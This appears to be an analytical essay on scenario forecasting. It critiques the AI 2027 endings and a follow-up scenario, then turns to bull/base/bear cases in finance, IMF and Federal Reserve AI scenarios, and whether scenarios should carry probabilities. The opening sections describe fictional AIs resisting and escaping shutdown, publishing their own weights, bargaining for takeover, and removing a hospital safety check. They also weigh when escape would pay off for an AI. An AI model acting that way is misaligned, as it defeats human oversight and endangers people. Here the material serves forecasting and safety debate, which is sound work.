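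The AI Futures Project compares forecasting the strategy of AI systems that outperform people to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The team still included details because it thought the project would lose much of its value if it said only that the AI would find some way to win. The tabletop exercises had forced the team to be specific, and it believed it understood the situation better as a result.

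The chess comparison also applies to the race ending. A spectator may be confident that the stronger player will win without predicting a single move, and a reader may likewise think the takeover is more likely than the sham treaty or the biological weapons.

### Luck, advice and equal billing

The MIRI commentator considers only the race ending realistic and sees "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The commentator argues that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would foresee a shutdown and escape from its data centre as a precaution. The commentator adds that national leaders would probably treat misalignment as a management problem and call for better oversight, and that if one country rolled back its best models, the other would overtake it.

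The team concedes much of this. In an appendix, they describe the slowdown as a way to muddle through with luck, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles, and they call its technical assumptions optimistic. Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points besides the vote. Kokotajlo went further in a comment on a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). He admitted it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

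If success is unlikely, any story about how things could go well will need luck, so luck alone is not a good objection to one. Agent-4's passivity is a more serious problem. If a real system would resist, the slowdown may not be the most likely route to success, and a reader would learn the wrong lesson about what success requires. In 2025 the team argued that escape would usually do an AI more harm than good, since the company might notice and a trusted AI could design its own successor. But that argument is much weaker once the AI expects its developers to shut it down.

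Readers can also mistake the slowdown ending for advice, because it is hopeful and the other ending is disastrous. The AI Futures Project added two notes saying that the ending is not a recommendation, one of them linked at the branch point. The team endorses the vote to slow down, but it does not endorse many of the choices that follow. For instance, the President rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose", OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI, and a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world.

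The hopeful ending leaves open what this committee does with its power. In another appendix, the team considers it plausible that the members would hand control back to democratic institutions, and also plausible that they would keep it and rule as a permanent oligarchy.

Another worry is that a bleak prediction may help bring itself about, for example by persuading governments that they have no choice but to race. In its footnotes, the team denies intending this and hopes its predictions turn out to be wrong. The MIRI commentator agrees that people should not assume a race is inevitable, but thinks forecasters should still say what they believe. The commentator also thinks common knowledge of the danger could help people change course.

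The scenario also gives its two endings equal prominence, although the team did not think them equally likely. Both open with a 6–4 vote and run to 2030 or beyond. When AXRP's interviewer asked why a forecast should include the less likely ending, Lifland replied partly that the team found both outcomes plausible. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but "plausible" could describe a 5% chance or a 70% one. The Centre for Future Generations' paired endings also leave their likelihoods unclear. Without numbers, readers may drift towards even odds, a tendency known as partition dependence. The commentator suggested clearly labelling the slowdown ending as an exercise in hope.

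### A scenario with competing AIs

A writer can also change an assumption near the beginning and see whether the story ends differently. At the start of 2026, a participant in the research training programme MATS did this with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo. The resulting AI Futures Project scenario makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The story keeps the original dates so that differences in timing do not affect the comparison.

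Competition pushes the companies to release powerful AI earlier. One rival's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public and the government therefore take later warnings about Agent-4 more seriously, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It publishes its own weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it.

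In November, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only about a 10% chance of taking over the world. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones, and the United States retaliates without escalating further. The two systems conclude that they probably can't provoke a large enough war, so they decide to bargain with Elara-3, the AI that now leads the American effort and sides with humans. Elara-3 and its human allies keep the Earth and a quarter of the resources in space, and the two misaligned systems get the other three quarters.

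The MIRI commentary had anticipated much of this. Its author expected several companies to stay close together, and thought that countries such as India and Russia would gladly host an escaped Agent-4, as both do in the new scenario. A critic's disagreement with one story can thus become the starting point for another that covers some of the futures the first left out.

However, the better outcome in the new scenario may owe as much to its other assumptions as to competition. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is somewhat more competent, and that AI systems are better at persuasion. Its writer admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

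The scenario has only one ending, but an author's note describes another, in which the deal among the AI systems collapses and a world war follows. The writer found it hard to say which outcome was more likely and chose the one in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. That is a good reason to choose an ending for a story, but it isn't evidence that the ending is more likely. A reader who skipped the note would assume that the writer expected the deal to hold, especially as another note says that the events represent the writer's view of what is most likely.

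Kokotajlo thought the sudden treaty was a little too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing or a third world war might have broken out. But similar reversals happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises, so he took the ending seriously.

The new ending closely resembled the slowdown ending in *AI 2027*, which surprised the writer because the middle of the story had been so different. Two attempts at other endings had run into problems. The resemblance might mean that many paths lead to a bargain enforced by a new AI. But it is weak evidence, because the writer took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and worked with two of its authors. The writer was unsure whether the resemblance came from reality or from a lack of imagination.

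### A plan instead of a fork

The team presented the policy recommendations it had promised in 2025 as a normative scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and each verifies that the other complies. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, the world then spends a cautious decade working on alignment and spreading power widely, while keeping the process reversible. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year.

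Rodriguez and Cox describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The *AI 2027* team had introduced the second as the hopeful one. By 2026 Lifland also had reservations, telling AXRP that it "maybe doesn't end great either" because a few people may hold most of the power. Lifland thought the people in that ending barely get by. The team's new scenario, which was unfinished at the time of the interview, would show what it would take to have a very high chance of success.

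AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a distinction between the two, which Lifland accepted. The slowdown ending is mostly a forecast of what governments would do, combined with hopeful assumptions about the technical work. Plan A is an attempt to forecast the technical work if governments act as one would hope. A critic of the slowdown should therefore ask whether a few months could be enough to make AI safe, and a critic of Plan A should ask whether the US and Chinese governments would sign the deal.

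One reader raised the second question in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader argued that Plan A assumes political leaders will soon see AI much as AI safety researchers do, and will link it to relations with China. The reader also objected that the plan omits an obvious possibility, a government takeover of the AI companies, and doubted that leaders who believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would leave it in private hands.

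A low chance of adoption would not by itself make Plan A a bad recommendation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both governments follow the plan, and a 90% chance of a good outcome if they do. The whole story then has a probability of only 4.5%. A forecaster would want to know the 4.5%, but a government deciding whether to follow the plan needs to compare the 90% with the chance of a good outcome under the alternatives.

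## Bull, base and bear cases, in finance and for AI

A government considering Plan A has to weigh how good each future would be against how likely it is. Stock analysts routinely handle a smaller version of this problem by valuing a company under bull, base and bear assumptions, and some then weight the three values by probability. In late 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the chair of the US Federal Reserve each described three ways AI could affect the economy, but the IMF did not say which of its three was most likely.

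### Three values for one share

One simple way to value a share is to multiply sales per share by the profit margin, which gives earnings per share, and then by the price investors will pay for each dollar of earnings (the multiple). The bull and bear cases repeat the calculation with different assumptions. In the invented example below, a company rents out computing power for AI. Its shares trade at 100 today, and the values are for a year from now.

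| Case | Sales per share | Profit margin | Earnings per share | Multiple | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 32 | 20% | 6.40 | 25 | 160 |
| Base | 25 | 20% | 5.00 | 22 | 110 |
| Bear | 20 | 12.5% | 2.50 | 16 | 40 |

Sales are only 20% lower in the bear case than in the base case, but the share is worth 64% less because the margin and the multiple are also lower, and the three effects compound. If sales alone fell to 20, the share would still be worth 88. An analyst who changes one assumption at a time will get too narrow a range if the three tend to move together.

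As with Shell's oil provinces, the probability of the bear case depends on how closely its parts are connected. If weak sales, a low margin and a low multiple each had a 30% chance and were independent, the bear case would have a 2.7% chance. But a company with idle computers will probably cut its prices, which lowers its margin, and investors pay less for earnings they expect to shrink. If weak sales made a low margin 80% likely, and the two together made a low multiple 80% likely, the bear case would have a 19% chance.

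Part of the bull case comes from investors' enthusiasm rather than from the company's earnings. At the base multiple of 22, the bull earnings would make the share worth about 141, so the higher multiple accounts for 19 of the 50 points between the base and bull cases.

### Turning three values into one

With equal weights, the three cases average about 103. If the bull, base and bear cases have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the share is worth 99. With 25%, 60% and 15%, it is worth 112:

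0.25 × 160 + 0.60 × 110 + 0.15 × 40 = 112

Two analysts could therefore agree on all three cases and still disagree about whether to buy. Each percentage point of probability moved from the bear case to the bull case adds 1.2 to the share's value. If the base case has a 50% chance, the share is worth its current price of 100 when the bull case has about a 21% chance and the bear case about 29%, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI boom that precisely.

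A weighted value of 103 does not make the share a bargain at 100, either. A 3% gain over a year may be less than the interest on a safe bond, and with equal weights the buyer also accepts a one-in-three chance of losing 60%. An investor who could not afford that loss should look at the bear case separately, because the average does not show it.

Equal weights make the valuation depend on how many cases the analyst happens to write. If the analyst split the bear case into a mild one at 60 and a severe one at 20, four equal weights would give a value of 87.5, even though nothing about the company had changed.

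The right weights also depend on how extreme the cases are. The share will almost certainly not be worth exactly 160, 110 or 40, so each case represents a range of values. Suppose the analyst sees a 10% chance of a value above 160, a 10% chance of one below 40, and 110 as the median. The outer cases should each get a weight above 10%, because they also represent many of the values nearer the middle. Swanson's rule, a rule of thumb from the oil industry, gives such cases weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, which makes the share worth 104. But if the analyst meant the bear case as a disaster, with only a 1% chance of anything worse, a weight of 30% would be far too high.

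Assigning probabilities to the cases may also change how analysts behave. In 2013 ForexLive, a currency news site, reposted a blogger's account of a former student who was abolishing target prices, the single figures that analysts expect shares to reach. The former student wanted analysts to discuss payoffs and probabilities rather than focus on one scenario, and thought this would give them "psychological cover" when they were wrong. An analyst who gave the bear case a 30% chance can accept bad news more easily than one with a target of 160, who is tempted to dismiss it.

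This is only an anecdote, but the reasoning is sensible. The drawback is that an analyst who gives every outcome some probability is never plainly wrong, and readers can judge the probabilities only from a long record.

### What analysts' cases have predicted

The investment bank Morgan Stanley began requiring bull, base and bear cases in its analysts' reports in 2007, and UBS, Barclays and other banks have published similar cases. Researchers therefore have a large record to study. One sample, limited to Morgan Stanley reports that followed an earnings call, contains 4,366 reports by 125 analysts on 624 companies.

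In *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?*, Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016) used the bank's reports from 2007 to 2012 to test whether the distance between the bull and bear cases means anything. Dividing this distance by the average of the two cases gives a spread that can be compared across shares with different prices. A bull case of 190 and a bear case of 95 give a spread of 67%, while the invented company above has a spread of 120%.

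Joos and colleagues found that wider spreads between bull and bear cases went with riskier businesses and predicted both larger long-run valuation errors and changes in companies' underlying results. Analysts therefore had some idea which of their valuations were less reliable, and they expressed it in the cases, which they could not have done with a single target price.

However, the result concerns the size of the errors, so an investor can't use it to predict whether a share with a wide spread will do better or worse than the analyst expects. It also doesn't show that the ranges were wide enough. An analyst could be right to give a young technology company three times the spread of a water utility, and both share prices could still end up outside their ranges far too often.

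The target price's position within the range can help predict whether a share will do better or worse than the target implies. For the invented company, a target of 110 lies 58% of the way from the bear case to the bull case, and a target of 150 lies 92% of the way. Among shares that analysts expected to rise, those with targets nearer the bull case tended to fall further short of the valuation and earn lower returns. Among shares that analysts expected to fall, the target's position had no such predictive value.

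Targets near the bull case disappoint more than others, which suggests that the analysts who set them were too optimistic. If the analysts had good reason to think favourable outcomes were more likely, these targets should not disappoint more. Investors can therefore be more suspicious of a target the closer it is to the bull case. Where an analyst publishes only a target, investors can partly estimate where it falls between the bear and bull cases from the company's characteristics.

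AI scenarios have no comparable record. Shares have a market price every trading day, and a single bank produced thousands of sets of cases to compare with those prices. The IMF's AI scenarios of October 2026 are one set of three scenarios, and their main figures are for 2028 and 2029. It will be a long time before anyone can tell whether a wide spread between AI scenarios signals real uncertainty as reliably as a wide spread between analysts' cases.

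### The IMF's three scenarios

The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives a central forecast, called the baseline, and assesses the risks around it. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the baseline puts world economic growth at 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The baseline assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. The base case is therefore conditional, and a reader who expects the AI boom to continue at full speed disagrees with one of its assumptions.

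The IMF simulated three departures from this baseline. 葛 (2026) gives the main figures in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

| Scenario | What happens | World output compared with the baseline | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI spreads faster and raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five | 0.6% higher by 2029, and nearly 1% higher in the long run | Inflation stays mild |
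| Capacity bottleneck | Asian hardware suppliers cannot keep up, so prices jump and productivity gains come later | 0.2% higher by 2029 | US inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by about 0.7 points |
| Market correction | The expected productivity gains do not arrive on time, and investors revalue technology companies | 1.1% lower by 2028 | US shares fall by 20%; output is 1.8% lower in the US and 1.7% lower in the Asian economies that supply AI hardware |

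凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives another figure for the correction, which it says could cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. That is a change in one year's growth rate, whereas the 1.1% is a gap in the level of output. The two would be consistent if output were still about 0.2% above the baseline in 2027, perhaps because the boom had lasted longer than the IMF expects. Adding them together would count most of the loss twice.

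The set also differs from a bull, base and bear case because its central forecast is a fourth future, the baseline, rather than the bottleneck. According to 凤凰网, the bottleneck holds back growth at first, but AI eventually delivers its promised gains. The bottleneck scenario is therefore somewhat bearish in the short run and mildly bullish by 2029. Averaging the three effects on output would give a loss of 0.1%, but the figure would be meaningless because it leaves out the baseline and mixes two different years.

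The correction's 1.1% loss is also not directly comparable with the 0.6% gain from strong returns, because the gain grows over time, to nearly 1%. If output recovered from the correction within a few years, strong returns could add more output in total than the correction removed, even though the correction looks larger in the table.

The favourable scenario also shows only the benefit of AI beyond what the baseline already assumes. In October, IMF head Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year over the next decade. That would raise output by about 5% after ten years, compared with nearly 1% in the strong-returns scenario. The difference may arise because the baseline already includes much of the gain. Whatever the reason, readers cannot take the 1% as the IMF's estimate of AI's total contribution.

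The IMF's set of cases also does not cover the range of expert opinion. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), a box in its June report, notes that estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from modest gains to a transformation of the economy. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year, even with a deliberate slowdown. Someone who expected growth like that would consider the IMF's bull case an extreme bear case.

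The baseline has changed during the year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* reported that in January the IMF expected growth of 3.3% in 2026. By July the IMF expected 3.0%, and in October 3.1%. These revisions are about as large as the bottleneck's total effect on world output by 2029. War and oil prices can therefore easily hide the difference between some AI scenarios, and telling in 2029 which one happened will require data on chip prices, productivity and investment as well as growth.

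### How a correction would spread

Investors could lose confidence in AI if the technology disappoints, profits fall far below expectations, AI systems escape control, or there are devastating cyberattacks, according to 凤凰网. Igan told 葛 that falling share prices would then make investors poorer, that Asian economies would sell less hardware, and that the trouble could reach government bond markets. Even countries that had gained nothing from the boom could suffer.

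The way companies finance AI could make a fall worse. Georgieva points out that the largest cloud computing companies invest in AI laboratories, which then buy computing power from those same companies. If a laboratory failed, a cloud company that had invested in it would lose both an investment and a customer. The cloud companies have also borrowed heavily, and their share of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. According to 凤凰网, defenders of the boom reply that Google, Microsoft and similar companies have large cash reserves.

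Because these misfortunes are connected, as they were for the invented company, they are more likely to happen together than if they were independent, and the bear case deserves more weight. The connections can also make the case worse. Georgieva describes a severe version in which losses cascade through the AI industry and across borders.

The IMF stressed that the correction was not a forecast and declined to say which scenario was more likely. There is a wider dispute about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. Igan wrote the scenarios to find out what policymakers should do in each future. Central banks can also use scenarios to explain how they would respond to different events without promising a particular interest rate. When 葛 asked whether talking about so many unknowns might itself create uncertainty, Igan agreed that it could.

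### Warsh's three futures

Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, described a similar set of scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), they were illustrations rather than forecasts.

In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity, and both workers and owners of capital benefit. Growth stays above its long-run average, and the United States remains close to full employment. In the second, growth is similarly strong, but AI replaces some workers instead of assisting them, and unemployment rises. In the third, the expected returns on AI investment fall and share prices follow, which slows the economy and causes what Warsh called "a more notable rise in unemployment".

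Warsh spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence". Rugaber (2026) explains in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that an executive order requires federal agencies to use this term for AI. His use of the term does not mean that the scenarios assume superintelligence in the sense of *AI 2027*.

Rugaber also notes that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many colleagues at the Federal Reserve blame data centre construction for faster price rises. Warsh had previously argued that AI would let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which could allow lower interest rates. The three scenarios in the speech leave out something like the IMF's bottleneck, in which AI lives up to its promise but the central bank still has to raise rates. This omission matters because several of Warsh's colleagues already supported further rate rises, and a central bank that prepared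 only for those three scenarios could be unprepared for one that had partly begun.

Besides the speech, Federal Reserve staff have begun to evaluate different AI scenarios. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, reports that these range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure. An attack could happen in any of Warsh's three futures, so it is better to treat it as a separate risk than as a fourth case with its own share of the total probability.

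The three futures can also overlap. AI could replace many workers while competition kept its developers from earning the returns their investors expected. The futures could also follow one another. 凤凰网 reports Georgieva's view that people tend to overestimate a new technology's early effects and underestimate its later ones, so some turmoil is likely even if the gains eventually come. For example, internet shares crashed in 2000, but the internet later transformed much of the economy.

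An analyst can weight cases by probability only if exactly one of them will happen. To apply the method to Warsh's futures, an analyst would first have to choose a date and define the boundaries between the futures, such as a 20% fall in share prices or an unemployment rate above 6% by the end of 2028. Without a common date, someone could consistently give the bust a 60% chance by 2028 and the boom a 60% chance by 2035, because both could happen.

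### A bear case on capabilities

The economic bear cases mostly concern returns on investment. Others predict that AI itself will improve more slowly. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau*, a shortage of useful data slows progress, so companies can't trust agents to work alone, and disappointed investors eventually put less money into the next model.

The prediction about investors had not come true by late 2026. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, 凤凰网 reports, that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of its annual output. South Korea, a major supplier of AI hardware, exported over 80% more in September 2026 than a year earlier. Investors were nervous in October, when chip shares fell and two Australian data-centre companies suspended their plans to go public, but this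 was far from a general loss of interest.

Spending is weak evidence about capabilities, since investors can be wrong for years, but forecasts that follow AI research more closely are also evidence against a plateau. Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything before 2028 would make little sense if progress had already levelled off. *Plateau* could still be right about a later slowdown, but it is a poor description of the years since its publication.

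A sceptic might now make a narrower argument. AI has become very good at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and developers can train a system on the result. Management, diplomacy and much scientific work give slower and less certain feedback, so progress there might lag behind. A sceptic who argues this way can accept almost every recent success in mathematics and still predict that AI will not soon replace most workers. A useful bear case of this kind needs to name specific tasks and dates, because otherwise its supporters can respond to each new success by saying that the task was easy to check.

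Slow adoption is a different reason for caution. Georgieva writes that technological transformations are rarely quick, because businesses, employees and consumers have to adapt. An AI system could be good enough to do a job several years before an employer reorganises the work around it. The delay would disappoint investors who had expected quick profits, but it would provide almost no evidence about the limits of the technology.

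### Why "bull" is ambiguous for AI

A bull case for a company's shares has a clear meaning because everyone is valuing the same thing. An AI bull may expect rapid technical progress, rising share prices, strong economic growth, or a good future for people in general, so one outcome can be a bull case by one measure and a bear case by another.

Even investors have to distinguish AI progress from profit. In the summary of its April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF warned that more intense competition could reduce the expected profits of AI companies even if productivity rises as hoped. If five laboratories released equally good models, they would have to cut their prices, and most of the benefit would go to their customers. Duprey (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Outlined 3 Possible Futures for AI Yesterday*, similarly advises investors to look at free cash flow (the cash a company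 has left after its investments) and not assume that every dollar spent on AI will pay off.

Workers may do badly even when both the technology and the shares do well. Georgieva warns that faster growth from AI could come with lower incomes for workers, wider inequality and a smaller tax base. A finance ministry that budgeted on the bull case for growth might therefore collect less tax than expected, just as more people needed unemployment benefits. Georgieva also says AI has had no apparent effect on the overall job market so far. However, employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10% fewer workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

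Warsh's futures have a fairly clear order from best to worst, at least at first. The broad boom is best for both shareholders and workers, and the bust is worst for both, because it lowers share prices and causes the larger rise in unemployment. But after ten years, the future with strong growth and job displacement could be the worst for many workers. People who lose their jobs in a slump can often return to similar ones when the economy recovers, whereas people replaced by AI may find that no similar jobs exist.

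The order is also a poor guide to how capable AI becomes in each case. The displacement future might well require the most capable AI of the three, since a system has to be very good at a job before a company can do without the person who does it. In the bust, AI might be disappointing, or it might be excellent but sell for too little to repay its investors.

An average across scenarios can hide a change that matters, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the broad boom has a 40% chance, displacement 30% and the bust 30%. An index of AI shares would stand at 150 in the boom, 140 under displacement and 50 in the bust, and unemployment would be 4%, 10% and 8% respectively. The probability-weighted average is 117 for the index and 7% for unemployment. If ten percentage points of probability move from the broad boom to displacement, the average for the index falls only to 116, but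 average unemployment rises to 7.6%. A minister of labour would want to know immediately about this change, which an investor would hardly notice.

Safety makes a single scale even less useful. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI progresses faster than almost any analyst's bull case would require, then kills almost everyone. An analyst in that world who valued shares twelve months ahead might have been right to recommend them for most of 2027. Conversely, a treaty restricting the most powerful systems could lower the share prices of the companies that build them while making a catastrophe less likely.

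Safety failures can also affect markets. The IMF includes AI systems that escape control among the events that could destroy investors' confidence. A frightening but contained incident in 2027 might cause a crash, stricter rules and slower progress. This would be a bear case for investors and capabilities, but it could be a bull case for safety if it led governments and companies to prevent a worse incident later.

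## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The IMF would not say which of its AI scenarios was more likely, and the Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. Both choices fit a tradition that goes back to Kahn and Wack. But some planners used probabilities from early on. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities. Wilson later moved to SRI International, a research and consulting organisation, worked closely with the Shell planners and stopped using probabilities.

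### The case against numbers

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. Managers learn to rely on them, and then the forecasts fail just when the business environment changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack feared that a forecast could become a substitute for thinking, and attaching probabilities to scenarios could have the same effect. If planners label three scenarios 60%, 30% and 10%, managers may prepare for the first and ignore the others, even if the 10% scenario would bankrupt the company.

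Millett favours probabilities but sets out several more objections to them. A figure of 30% looks more precise than the judgement behind it and can distract managers from the causes described in the scenario. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how likely it is, so a demand for numbers may split a group that has to carry out the plan together.

Another difficulty is that probabilities must add up to 100% over a complete list of outcomes, and planners looking decades ahead know that their list is incomplete. They can give a share to "none of these", like the 90% outside the two endings in the earlier *AI 2027* example. That share would be a guess, but it would remind readers that the listed stories do not cover everything.

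Some opponents of probabilities say that managers should consider all scenarios equally likely. This is inconsistent, because it assigns every scenario the same probability. Abdelwahed and colleagues make the more careful claim that the scenarios in a set are equally plausible, meaning only that each could happen.

Planners often treat plausibility and probability as competing approaches. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin trace the history of both words and argue that planners should combine the two in new ways rather than choose between them. Their paper therefore does not support a ban on assigning probabilities to scenarios.

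### What readers do without numbers

The best-known version of this dispute was about climate change. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It gave them no probabilities and said that none was a "best-guess" scenario. But it excluded outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios, which suggests that a rough judgement of likelihood still shaped the set.

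Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that if scenarios came without probabilities, users would supply their own. An engineer who designs a sea wall has to assume something about future emissions, and probably knows less about them than the people who wrote the scenarios. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes a related worry, that politicians would make whatever estimates suited their politics. Some climate researchers did supply their own probabilities, by giving every scenario equal weight.

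Wack's own experience supports Schneider. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's articles, notes that managers given three scenarios along a single dimension are tempted to pick the middle one as the most likely. Given one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario, they tend to split the difference. In both cases, they form a view without being given a number. Wack recommended describing different worlds, ideally two plus a "surprise-free" scenario based on existing thinking. This removes the obvious middle, but managers may still favour the surprise-free scenario because it is closest to what they already expect.

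Millett saw something similar in more than 100 scenario projects. Executives were drawn to the stories they found most interesting, which often reflected wishful thinking or the company's culture. Probabilities made them consider likely futures they disliked. Numbers also make hidden assumptions easier to find, because colleagues can ask someone who says 20% why it isn't 40%.

Most of these projects used a method from the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. The planners chose up to 24 factors, listed two to four possible outcomes for each and gave every outcome a starting probability. Experts then scored how each outcome would affect the others, and software adjusted the probabilities and counted how often each combination came up. In an AI exercise, tight controls on chip exports might start at 50% and become less likely in runs where the United States and China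 sign a treaty. The software applies the experts' judgements consistently but cannot check whether they are right.

Millett had managed some of this software and later ran a firm that offered such work, so he had long experience of the method and a commercial interest in it. Even so, he recommends using probabilities only where a team understands them, has the time and money, and works for an organisation that trusts quantitative methods.

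Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied to Schneider that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the IPCC's scenario report and also co-wrote the 2004 essay with Lempert, which makes the argument more fully. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a physical quantity that researchers can estimate by comparing simulations with temperature records since 1856. Emissions, by contrast, depend on population, technology and policy, which affect one another and may behave differently in future, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

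This is a good reason to trust probabilities for emissions less than probabilities for climate sensitivity. But the engineer still has to choose a height for the wall. A poor estimate from specialists may be better than the engineer's own guess, unless there is a sensible way to choose a height without estimating probabilities.

### Choosing with and without a probability

Suppose a hospital can let an AI system order drugs on its own (option A) or pay pharmacists to check every order (option B). In the good future the system is reliable, and in the bad one it makes serious mistakes. The payoffs below are invented and are in millions of dollars. "Regret" is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future.

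| Option | Payoff, good future | Payoff, bad future | Regret, good future | Regret, bad future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: system alone | 10 | −50 | 0 | 45 |
| B: pharmacists check | 4 | −5 | 6 | 0 |

An option's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by probability. If the good future has probability p, then:

- A is worth 10p − 50(1 − p), or 60p − 50.
- B is worth 4p − 5(1 − p), or 9p − 5.

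A is worth more only if 51p is greater than 45, which means that the good future must be more than about 88% likely.

The minimax regret rule needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 45 and B's is 6, so the rule picks B. Shell's planners made a less formal calculation of this kind in 1973. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, one delaying the oil crisis by 5 years, roughly the time needed to bring a new facility into service, and the other by 15 years, roughly the time needed to pay it off. According to Wack, they used these to measure the regret of preparing for a disruption that did not come.

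Minimax regret has serious weaknesses as a general decision rule. If the system were 99.9% likely to be reliable, A would be worth about 9.9 million and B only 4.0 million, but the rule would still select B. The rule can also amount to an assumption about probabilities. With two options and two futures, it always leads to the same choice as treating the futures as equally likely.

Adding an option that the hospital would not choose can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose the hospital could borrow heavily to sell the system to other hospitals, which would bring in 60 million in the good future and lose 60 million in the bad one. The largest regrets would then be 50 for A, 56 for B and 55 for the new option, so the rule would switch from B to A even though neither had changed. A planner could therefore influence the decision by choosing which options to list, just as an analyst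 can move an equally weighted share value by splitting the bear case.

### How likely would a future have to be?

The middle course is to calculate how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. In the hospital example, the bad future justifies option B if its probability is above about 12%. Two advisers who put it at 20% and 60% can stop arguing, because both should choose B. If another adviser says 5%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the hospital has a good reason to pay for more tests of the system.

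Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. For these cases, Lempert and colleagues recommend starting with the policies and looking for the conditions under which each would fail. The usual method, which they call predict-then-act, estimates the probabilities first and then ranks the policies.

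Both methods may run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions. Under predict-then-act, analysts report how probable the various results are. Under the alternative, often called robust decision making, they identify the runs where a policy does badly and look for what those runs have in common. They then try to find a cheap hedge against these conditions, and only afterward ask how likely the remaining dangers would have to be to justify a different policy. In one climate study, Lempert and Schlesinger found that the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on two uncertainties, the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. Policymakers could then concentrate on those two and leave most of the others unsettled.

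A robust policy performs fairly well compared with its alternatives across many futures, even if it is the best in only a few. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists checked only the most dangerous drugs, for a payoff of 7 million in the good future and −8 million in the bad one. This hedge would have a regret of 3 million in either future. It would also have the highest expected value of the three options if the probability of the good future were between 50% and 93%. Advisers who put that probability at 60% and 90% would disagree about whether A or B is better, but both should prefer the hedge.

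Lempert and colleagues admit that this method also involves judgement. Analysts decide which models, assumptions and policies to include, and a critic should ask whether an omitted one would make the chosen policy fail. Lempert and colleagues also accept that predict-then-act is probably better where science defines the problem well or where there are few ways to hedge.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the bad future cost the hospital 500 million under option A, the good future would have to be almost 99% likely to justify A. People who agree on the probability of a disaster may still disagree about the decision because they disagree about how bad it would be.

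### How a high-emissions scenario became "business as usual"

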